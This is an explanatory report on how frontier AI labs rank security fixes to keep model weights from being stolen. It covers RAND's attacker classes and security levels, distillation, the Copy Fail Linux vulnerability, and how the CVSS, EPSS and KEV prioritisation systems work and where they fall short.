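# Ranking security fixes at AI labs to prevent theft of model weights

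## Model weights, vulnerabilities and the queue of fixes

Vulnerability prioritisation means deciding which weaknesses in a computer system to repair first when there isn't time to repair them all. Every large organisation does this in some form, but frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

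### What a thief gets

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) call all the numbers a model learns this way "weights". A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage and are expensive to produce. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

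A thief who has the weights skips nearly all of that and, according to RAND, needs only two more things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might infer from them anyway. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts stolen weights, which can be used at once, with stolen research ideas such as a training method, which are useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply them.

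The thief also escapes supervision. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, pointed out that users can run models with published weights on their own machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor use and misuse. The same must hold for a stolen copy.

A lab has no equivalent of a password reset for stolen weights, because a copied file is as good as the original and its holder can copy it again. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its notes cite a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The damage shrinks as better models come out, but the developer can do little to speed that up. So a lab gains less than most companies from discovering a breach afterwards, and it matters more which vulnerabilities it fixed beforehand.

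A rival can also obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a larger one. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reproduces this definition from a joint notice by three US security agencies in September 2026. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale, but also recognised it as a legitimate research technique. The attacker uses the model as a customer, or through many fake customer accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese labs.

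Distillation needs no break-in, so patching servers does not prevent it. A lab has to counter it with account checks, query limits and the detection of odd usage. The rival gets an imitation of the model, which it must still pay to train. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of such models may not hold up over time. RAND's report covers mimicry as well as copying, so it includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, the distinct routes by which an attacker could get at a model. For a team ranking security fixes, however, preventing distillation and preventing the theft of weights are separate jobs.

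### One flaw, from discovery to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working technique or program that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system, went through this whole cycle in the spring of 2026.

Copy Fail affects most versions of Linux released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). It lets someone who can already run programs on a machine as an ordinary user take full control of it, which is called "local privilege escalation". Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, reported it to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Lee had found it partly with the firm's AI-assisted scanning tool, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). A patch entered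 the main Linux code on 1 April. On 22 April the flaw received an entry, known as a "CVE", in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with the identifier CVE-2026-31431. It was publicly disclosed on 29 April, and within 24 hours a reliable exploit was on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to deal with it, according to VPN Central's *CISA warns Linux Copy Fail flaw is being exploited to gain root access* (2026).

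The patch came nine days after the report, which is quick. But the fix was then in public code for three weeks without a CVE, so teams that build their work lists from the CVE catalogue had nothing to rank. At disclosure, some major Linux distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that organisations install) had still not shipped the update. CISA confirmed attacks two days later.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists. Copy Fail was not strictly a zero-day at disclosure, because the patch was four weeks old, but anyone waiting for a distribution to ship that patch was in much the same position. If an attacker had found the flaw in the years before Lee did, it would have been a zero-day, and it would have had no score and appeared in no catalogue or list.

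### Why the queue never empties

*Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of studies by the Cyentia Institute with Kenna Security, counts a vulnerability as "closed" once its owner has patched it or otherwise dealt with it. In Volume 8, which draws on data from 500 firms, the median organisation closed about 15% of its open vulnerabilities each month, up from 10% in earlier volumes. Empirical Security's *Capacity is King* reports that, in the same study, a low-capacity organisation closed 6.6% a month and a high-capacity one closed 27.1%. GRC Outlook reports that the figure stays near 15% however large the firm's computer systems are, presumably because a bigger firm has more vulnerabilities but also more staff to handle them.

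If *N* new vulnerabilities turn up each month and the firm closes a share *s* of whatever is open, the backlog *B* stops growing when closures equal arrivals (*s* × *B* = *N*), so *B* = *N* ÷ *s*. A firm that closes 15% a month therefore ends up with a lasting backlog of almost seven months' worth of new flaws. At 6.6% the backlog is fifteen months' worth, and at 27.1% it is a little under four. These figures are rough, because real arrivals are not steady and firms do not close old and new flaws at the same rate, but no plausible adjustment brings the backlog to zero.

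The evidence suggests that the backlog includes dangerous flaws that firms are slow to fix. The flaws on CISA's list should be among the first that anyone fixes. But CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. The security firm Qualys contributed more than a billion repair records to the study, and Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Copy Fail went from disclosure to confirmed attacks in two days. That is a single, notorious case, but a 43-day median also gives attackers plenty of time to exploit flaws that get less attention.

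All these figures describe companies in general. A well-funded frontier lab may well do better, but it also has its own reasons to delay fixes. A new Linux kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, and restarting machines in the middle of a long training run is expensive.

### Patching and the rest of hardening

For organisations that could not patch Copy Fail at once, Sophos' *Proof-of-concept exploit available for Linux Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* recommended temporary mitigations and limiting exposure to untrusted code running on the machine. Letting fewer people and programs run code on a server reduces the risk from Copy Fail and from similar flaws found later. Such changes are part of hardening, which covers anything that makes a system harder to break into, including patching.

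Patching may not be the largest part of protecting model weights. The urgent steps that Nevo and colleagues recommend to labs include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running programmes against insider threats, none of which involves a patch. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, ranging from bribery to wiretaps, and only one is an attack on software that its owner failed to update. According to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Fully patching the network would have done little to stop someone who already worked there.

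Some hardening measures work because the weights are so large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, calls for a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the enclosures that hold the weights, to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. If the limit were one megabit per second, a round number that is not from the draft, a single terabyte would take about 93 days to leave. The limit would also make training one model across several sites much harder, perhaps infeasible. Other items in the draft, such as specially constructed buildings and hardware with new security features, need years of lead time.

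A lab's queue of fixes includes both one-hour software updates and construction projects. Most public ranking methods deal only with the software updates, because public scores exist for CVEs but not for problems such as too many people being able to read the weights.

### Ranking by risk

In risk-based ranking, a team estimates three things for each possible fix: the likelihood *p* that an attacker will use the weakness, the harm *h* if that happens, and the burden *c* of the fix in money, staff time or interrupted work. It then does the fixes with the highest *p* × *h* ÷ *c* first. Empirical Security describes the problem as optimisation under a constraint, in which a team can fix only so much and the result depends as much on what it picks as on how fast it works.

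When the possible harm is very large and irreversible, the ranking of fixes depends on small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate from past cases. In an invented example, a flaw in an office mail server has a 20% chance of being exploited this year, would do 5 units of harm, and takes one day to fix. Fixing it avoids an expected 1 unit of harm per day of work. A flaw in a machine that holds model weights has a 1% chance of being exploited, would do 1,000 units of harm, and takes five days to fix, which gives 2 units per day. The second flaw therefore goes first, although attackers are twenty times less likely to exploit it. If the true chance is 0.25%, however, fixing it avoids only 0.5 units per day, and the mail server goes first.

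The formula also treats each weakness separately, but attackers combine them. Copy Fail is extremely useful to an attacker, but only one who can already run code on the machine. Its *p* on a given server therefore depends on every other weakness that might let an attacker in, and fixing one of those changes the value of all the fixes that come after it.

In practice nobody estimates all three quantities from scratch, and the published methods mostly supply one of them. Severity scores such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rate how bad a flaw is from 0 to 10, which is closest to *h*. Copy Fail scored 7.8. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates *p* as the probability that someone somewhere will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list records flaws that attackers have already exploited. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability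 Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that turns facts about the flaw and the organisation into an action instead of a number. With security levels, the lab first decides which attacker it wants to stop, then works out what that would take.

The security levels commonly used for AI labs come from RAND and are based on five classes of attacker, grouped by "operational capacity", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full. OC1 is roughly one person with limited skills, a few days and $1,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and also includes insiders. OC4 is about a hundred people with a year, $10 million and a state's resources, and OC5 is a thousand people with years and up to $1 billion. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, aims to stop the class of the same number, so an SL3 system can likely thwart a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled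 employee. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

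## Severity scores: how CVSS ranks a flaw

FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and publishes its rules. The maker of the flawed product usually works out the score, and security teams elsewhere look it up in a database. FIRST released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. Version 3.1 is easier to explain because its scores come from a formula short enough to calculate by hand.

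### Eight metrics and a formula

By "the CVSS score", most people mean the base score. Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, called "base metrics", about the flaw, and FIRST assigns a fixed number to nearly every possible answer.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
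| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
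| Confidentiality (C) | How much the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the system out of action | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

"Attack Vector" here means only how close the attacker has to get, and has nothing to do with RAND's list of 38 routes to a model. If Scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

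- *S* = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × *S*
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If Scope changes, Impact becomes 7.52 × (*S* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*S* − 0.02)¹⁵, the final sum grows by 8%, and the numbers for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5. Whether or not Scope changes, a flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

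CVE-2019-6540 is a flaw in Medtronic heart devices. Their radio link had no encryption, so someone nearby could listen in. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, lists the flaw's metrics as Adjacent attack vector, Low attack complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, Scope unchanged, High confidentiality impact and no effect on integrity or availability. *S* is therefore 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84. The sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. This makes the flaw Medium on FIRST's scale of Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above).

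Copy Fail is scored as a local attack that has low complexity and requires low privileges, with High for all three impacts. These ratings give it 5.87 for Impact and 1.83 for Exploitability. The two add up to slightly more than 7.7, which CVSS rounds up to the published score of 7.8.

The formula gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight. This is a poor fit for protecting model weights, because a lab can restart a crashed server but can't get stolen weights back. With Scope unchanged, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read every file on a server but change nothing scores 7.5, the same as a flaw that only lets them crash the server. Even if Scope changes, a flaw that only exposes data cannot score above 8.6, so its base score is never Critical.

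The constants in the formula reflect judgements of severity, not direct measurements. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the constants until the formula roughly reproduced those bands. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metrics that it considered High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

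### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare the sets. FIRST used the comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe, then spread the ranking over the 0-to-10 scale, keeping the old bands. A flaw gets the score of its set, minus a small adjustment for how much less severe it is than the worst flaw in the set.

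Version 4.0 also changed what analysts rate. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that happen to exist on the target, such as a brief timing window the attacker has to hit. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around. Scope is gone, and analysts rate damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists "supplemental" metrics, which do not affect the score. One of these, Recovery, records only whether a system's services come back after an attack, so it does not mark a theft of weights as irreversible.

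### Threat and environment

FIRST intends the organisation that runs the software to adjust the base score with threat metrics, which cover what attackers can currently do with the flaw, and environmental metrics, which cover where the software is deployed and what it protects. Version 4.0 labels each score by the metrics it includes: CVSS-B for base only, CVSS-BT for base and threat, CVSS-BE for base and environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three.

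In version 3.1 the threat metrics (then called "temporal") are multipliers that can only lower the score. Exploit Code Maturity runs from 0.91, when no exploit is available, to 1, when reliable ones are circulating. An official fix multiplies the score by 0.95. If the kernel patch counts as an official fix, Copy Fail would have scored 6.8 before anyone published an exploit and 7.5 afterwards. Version 4.0 keeps only one threat metric, Exploit Maturity, with the values Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported.

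Environmental metrics let an analyst override any base metric and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on a particular machine. This partly fixes the problem of ranking theft against crashes. If a lab using version 3.1 sets the confidentiality requirement of its weights server to High and leaves availability at Medium, the file-reading flaw's score rises from 7.5 to 9.3 and the crashing flaw's score doesn't change. In version 4.0 the default requirement is already High, so setting it to High for the weights server has no effect on the score. The lab has to lower the requirement for its other machines instead.

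The adjustments can be large. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* starts with a flaw that scores 9.3. Putting the machine behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7. It falls to 6.4 once the analyst also records an intrusion prevention system, a machine that is not always running, administrator-only access, and an exploit that exists only as a proof of concept.

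Most published scores leave all this out because their publishers don't have the information. A software company can't know whether a customer has put its product on a locked-down server or on public WiFi. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says the database supplies only base metrics. Customers have to add the rest themselves. This requires an inventory of their machines, and FIRST's guide warns that maintaining one takes a "non-trivial amount of work". Threat data are easier to get because a program can look up known exploits in public sources.

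The base score is also static. Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* explains that a base score, "once set, is not expected to change", though an analyst may correct a mistake. Copy Fail's base score was 7.8 before attackers started using it and stayed at 7.8 afterwards, and it won't fall if the attacks stop. Recording the attacks in the threat metrics couldn't raise the score either, because leaving those metrics blank has the same effect as choosing the worst value. A base score therefore rates every flaw as though a working exploit already existed, while FIRST's guide says that three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits.

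### What "7.0 or above" selects

A common rule is to fix every flaw rated High or Critical, meaning a score of 7.0 or above. More than half of all published CVEs qualify. NIST processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, and half of that is close to sixty a day. No organisation runs all the affected software, but fixing half of the flaws that do apply is a problem at any size. A firm that closes 15% of its open vulnerabilities a month would need more than three months to fix half of them, and new ones would keep arriving.

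Most of that work goes to flaws with no known exploit. If 5% of CVEs have known exploits and the rule selects 50% of all CVEs, then even if it catches all of the exploitable ones, nine in ten of the flaws it selects have no known exploit. When tested against actual attacks, prediction models do better than the rule.

The cut-off is also less exact than its decimal point suggests. CVE-2019-6540 causes a total loss of confidentiality but falls half a point short, which is within the error that FIRST's group accepted when it built the formula. People also score inconsistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 68% of the users who rated the same flaws a second time gave a different severity.

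### Severity or risk

In December 2018 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published *Towards Improving CVSS*. According to IBM's summary, the paper explains how organisations misuse the score as a measure of risk. One of the researchers, Art Manion, was also a member of FIRST's CVSS group. In a TechTarget interview, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he called the theory behind CVSS sound but said that in practice people take the free base score, stop thinking and treat it as a risk assessment. He added that the scores start high by design and "nobody takes it lower".

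Manion also criticized the arithmetic. "Low" and "High" are ranks, like finishing places in a race, so multiplying and adding them doesn't give a meaningful quantity. Version 4.0 partly addresses this, since experts now compare whole combinations of metrics directly. Manion also objected that one equation can't suit everyone. The operator of a safety-critical machine, for example, cares far more about availability than confidentiality. The environmental metrics can shift that balance, contrary to Manion's claim that CVSS offers no way to do so, but hardly anyone who relies on published base scores will see the difference. The institute's researchers returned to the argument in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) and developed the SSVC decision tree as an alternative.

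Defenders of CVSS reply that it was meant only to measure severity. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that version 3.1 made this explicit and warned against using CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk. Bruce (2019), of Intel's product security team, argued in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list exchange about the Carnegie Mellon paper, that the misuse is a basic failure of vulnerability management and not a fault in CVSS. Sasha Romanosky, a RAND researcher who helped create CVSS, told CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* that it is imperfect but nobody has come up with anything better. Romanosky also conceded that the highest-scoring flaws were not always the ones attackers used, and later helped develop EPSS for that reason.

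Both sides agree that a base score is not a risk estimate, but they disagree about whether to blame the system or its users. The defenders are right about what the documents say, but a good deal of the misuse isn't the individual user's choice. Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat told CyberScoop that regulators and auditors treat NVD's score as a blanket figure and require organisations to fix everything above some level. A team under such a rule has to comply even if it has read FIRST's guidance.

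The gap between severity and risk is unusually wide for a lab. FIRST places monetary losses and threats to life outside the scope of CVSS, and the environmental metrics can adjust a score only by a limited amount. FIRST's guide gives the example of a screen showing the cafeteria menu, where the confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements are all low. Under version 3.1, Copy Fail would score 5.9 on that screen and 7.8 on a server holding model weights, even with all three requirements on the server set to High. The scores rank the server correctly above the screen, but a difference of about two points is almost no help in deciding how much more effort the server deserves.

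### NIST narrows its scoring

For years NVD tried to give every CVE its own severity score. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to score them all. CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. Staff "enriched" 45% more CVEs in 2025 than in any previous year, adding severity scores, lists of affected products and similar details, but still fell behind.

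NIST now prioritizes three groups of flaws, according to AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed*: those on CISA's KEV list, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software", which includes products with elevated privileges or access to sensitive data. NIST aims to process KEV entries within one working day. It still lists every other CVE, but marks it as lowest priority and doesn't schedule it for enrichment. NIST moved most of the backlog that had built up since early 2024 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can request enrichment of a particular CVE by email, and NIST will get to it as resources allow.

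NIST has also stopped routinely scoring CVEs that the registering organisation has already scored. Customers therefore often have only the score given by the company that made the flawed product. A second score sometimes differed from the first. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares NVD's ratings with those of CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. For CVE-2019-9536, the two agreed on seven of the eight metrics, but their disagreement about availability was enough to move the score from 6.1 to 6.8.

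Some software makers don't provide CVSS scores. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejects CVSS entirely in daniel.haxx.se's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), and FIRST's guide lists the Linux distributors Canonical and Debian among those that don't supply their own ratings. The curl maintainer notes that CISA fills in some of the missing scores. Where it doesn't, a rule such as "7.0 or above" can't be applied, and a tool that treats a blank as a zero will put the flaw at the bottom of the list. A team that ranks by severity therefore needs a separate rule for flaws without a score.

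NIST set its priorities by the potential for widespread harm, which is reasonable for a national database, but acknowledged that they may miss some high-impact flaws. Copy Fail, which got its CVE a week after the change, probably qualified immediately because it is in the core of an operating system. A flaw in a specialised tool that a few AI labs depend on and no federal agency uses might not qualify until CISA confirms that someone has exploited it.

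## Exploit prediction: how EPSS and lists of exploited flaws work

Unlike CVSS base scores, EPSS and the KEV list depend on what attackers do. EPSS forecasts which flaws they will try to exploit, and KEV records flaws they have already exploited. FIRST publishes EPSS scores for free, and 111 security products used them by January 2025, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025).

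### From a spreadsheet to a daily forecast

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presents a model for predicting whether attackers will exploit a flaw within twelve months of its disclosure. The first version was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts about the flaw into a probability. It had 16 inputs and ran in a spreadsheet. FIRST released it in April 2021, but users found a one-year forecast impractical because most were deciding what to patch in the coming month. Version 2, released in February 2022, predicted exploitation within the next 30 days and updated its scores daily. It had 1,164 inputs, which the EPSS team collected centrally.

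Before version 2 centralised the model, a team could use the EPSS spreadsheet to score a flaw that nobody else knew about. Since then, EPSS has scored only published CVEs. It therefore gives no score for a zero-day that only the attacker knows about, or for a bug in a lab's own software that never gets a CVE.

Version 3 came out in March 2023. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe its design in detail.

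### The inputs

Version 3 had 1,477 inputs for each CVE:

| Group | Inputs | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Which company or project made the flawed product |
| Type of weakness | 188 | The flaw's category in a standard catalogue of programming errors |
| Description | 147 | Phrases such as "remote attacker" or "code execution" |
| References | 17 | How many links the CVE entry has, and how many lead to patches, advisories, exploits and so on |
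| CVSS | 15 | The answers to the base metrics |
| Security-testing tools | 4 | Whether each of four tools can check for the flaw |
| Exploit code | 3 | Whether code is on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is on the KEV list or one of two lists from Google and Trend Micro |
| Social media | 3 | Twitter mentions over the past 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication of the CVE |

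The number of inputs in a group is a poor guide to the group's influence on predictions. Jacobs and colleagues used SHAP values, a standard method, to split each prediction into contributions from individual inputs. Exploit code had the largest average effect of any group. The most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE entry, presumably because a flaw accumulates links when many people are working on it. The phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution" came next.

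NIST's database, NVD, supplied 1,299 of the 1,477 inputs, consisting of vendor names, weakness types and CVSS answers. NIST stopped adding such details to most new CVEs in April 2026, so unless the current model gets them elsewhere, it has less information about the flaws that NIST considers low priority.

### What counts as exploitation

Training a model like this requires past cases with known outcomes. For version 3, these came from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, which run "honeypots" (decoy machines set up to attract attacks) and intrusion detection systems on real networks. Fortinet alone manages tens of thousands of devices. Most of these sensors compare activity with signatures of known exploits, and the organisations report which CVEs attackers tried to use on which days.

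The EPSS team merged the reports into a daily yes or no for each CVE. Between July 2016 and December 2022, it collected 6.4 million "yes" entries covering 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published.

Any attempt counts, even if it fails, for example because the machine is patched or doesn't run the flawed software. Some attempts come from researchers and security companies. Jacobs and colleagues could not separate these from malicious ones, though they believed the share was small. The sensors mostly monitor the public edge of networks, so they are less suited to detecting local attacks like Copy Fail.

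### Trees and calibration

Version 3 used gradient-boosted trees, implemented with XGBoost. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether exploit code is on GitHub and whether the description mentions a remote attacker. Each path through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the prediction. Training fits one tree to the data, then fits each new tree to the errors that remain. Version 3 was trained for 65 rounds, with trees up to 20 questions deep.

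To score a CVE, the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. If the total is *F*, the usual conversion to a probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*F*). A total of −3 gives 4.7%. If someone then publishes an exploit and the total rises to −1, the probability becomes 27%. (These totals are invented.)

Trees suit the problem because one fact can change the importance of another. Exploit code might matter much more for a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet than for one that requires physical access. A simple weighted sum gives the code the same weight in both cases. The developers also tried a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, but it did slightly worse.

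The final version 3 model of EPSS was trained on data from November 2021 to October 2022 and tested by comparing its predictions for 1 December with the attacks that the sensors recorded over the next 30 days. Part of the test measured calibration. In a calibrated model, about one in ten of the flaws that get a score of 10% see exploitation attempts within the window. When plotted against what actually happened, version 3's predictions lay very close to the line for perfect calibration.

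Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162 for version 3. This is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all CVEs, where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if an attempt occurred and 0 if not, so a perfect score is zero. Because exploitation is rare, a model can get a low score just by predicting low probabilities. Exploitation activity was recorded for nearly 8,000 of about 192,000 CVEs that month, so giving every CVE the same 4% probability would have scored about 0.04, much worse than version 3.

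EPSS can serve as the *p* in *p* × *h* ÷ *c* only if its scores are calibrated, so that a flaw scored 0.08 is twice as likely to be exploited as one scored 0.04.

### Reading a score

Every day, FIRST publishes a probability and a percentile for each CVE. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the percentile as the share of all CVEs that score the same or lower. In the December 2022 test, only 7.3% of CVEs had a probability of 0.088 or more, so a flaw with that probability was around the 93rd percentile despite having less than a one in ten chance of an exploitation attempt. A team that mistakes the percentile for a probability will badly overestimate the danger. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also has no official bands like CVSS's "High" and "Critical", so each organisation has to choose its own cut-off.

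The probability also covers exploitation anywhere in the world. SANS Internet Storm Center writes it as P(exploitation within 30 days | CVE is published), where the bar means "given that". A flaw can count as exploited even if attackers use it against very few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited CVEs never showed up at more than 0.02% of organisations (one in 5,000), and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. For most firms, then, the chance of an attack through a given flaw is far below its EPSS score. A frontier lab may be a more attractive target than most, but EPSS doesn't measure by how much.

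Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on a machine, but the result has the same problem. If a server has ten independent flaws with a probability of 5% each, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is the chance that the partners' sensors detect an attempt somewhere to exploit at least one of the ten flaws, not the chance that anyone attacks this server.

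An EPSS score doesn't go to 100% when attackers start using a flaw. FIRST trains the model on sensor reports of attacks but keeps recent reports out of the daily scoring for two reasons. First, the partners that supply the reports sell this information, and fewer people would need to buy it if a new sighting changed the free score. Second, sensors can miss attacks, so the lack of a sighting doesn't mean there was no attack. When the developers tried adding recent sightings as an input, the model started giving very low scores to every flaw without one.

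FIRST advises letting evidence of exploitation override the EPSS score, and says EPSS "works best just below the obvious". For example, Copy Fail's EPSS score no longer mattered once CISA confirmed attacks on it. The score isn't fully separate from that evidence, though, because version 3 of EPSS used presence on the KEV list as an input.

Attackers could also plant misleading material on GitHub or Twitter to change a flaw's EPSS score, or choose low-scoring flaws because defenders fix those last. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence of either in 2023, and they argued that drawing on many sources limits how much anyone can distort the inputs. Using many sources does not protect against attackers who choose low-scoring flaws.

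### Version 5

According to Wikipedia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*, FIRST announced version 4 in March 2025. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from the company whose team helped create the system, describes three main changes:

- **Modelling:** The developers changed the techniques that rank flaws by likelihood of exploitation, and the way they optimise them.
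- **Calibration:** They adjusted the conversion of the model's output into probabilities, so that scores match observed rates more closely.
- **Exploit code:** A separate program finds and categorises published exploit code before the main model uses it. The new version is better at recognising the code that signals a higher risk.

The exploit-code change is probably more important than it sounds. In 2022, GitHub gained 1,591 exploits, compared with 196 for Exploit-DB and 94 for Metasploit. Anyone can upload to GitHub, so a project that mentions a CVE might contain a reliable exploit, a harmless scanner or code that doesn't work. Version 3 combined all of this into one yes-or-no input.

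Empirical Security puts the overall improvement over version 4 at 23%, and says Anthropic recently recommended EPSS. The announcement doesn't name the new techniques, and FIRST says it doesn't share the model, code or underlying data, partly because of agreements with its commercial partners. Outsiders can compare the published scores with attacks they observe, but they can't rerun the model to find out why a flaw got its score.

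### The KEV list

CISA started the KEV list in November 2021 and decides what goes on it. According to Mell and Spring, a flaw qualifies only if it has a CVE identifier, attackers have exploited it, and it is relevant to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure. There must also be a remedy, such as a patch or a workaround, so a flaw under attack doesn't qualify until one exists.

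A flaw needs stronger evidence of exploitation to join CISA's list than to get an EPSS label. If scanners across the internet are trying a flaw but every relevant system is already patched or hardened, Mell and Spring count this as exploitation activity but say the flaw does not belong on the list. Evidence of real exploitation can come from an organisation's own logs, software vendors or security companies. Jacobs and colleagues complained that the list doesn't show the date of CISA's evidence or how long the attacks lasted, and entries typically stay on it permanently.

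The list is short, but it is growing faster. It had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 in early December 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than in 2025.

A flaw added to the KEV list isn't always new. Of the six that CISA added on 26 August 2026, two were eleven years old (ComplianceHub, 2026). Another was in NetScaler, a Citrix networking product. Citrix had released a patch on 30 June, so anyone who waited for the KEV entry before installing it did so eight weeks late.

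### What US agencies must do

The list came with a directive, BOD 22-01, which required federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline, usually within two weeks. Agencies also had to report their progress, though SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise agencies for missed deadlines. Copy Fail's two-week deadline in May 2026 came under these rules.

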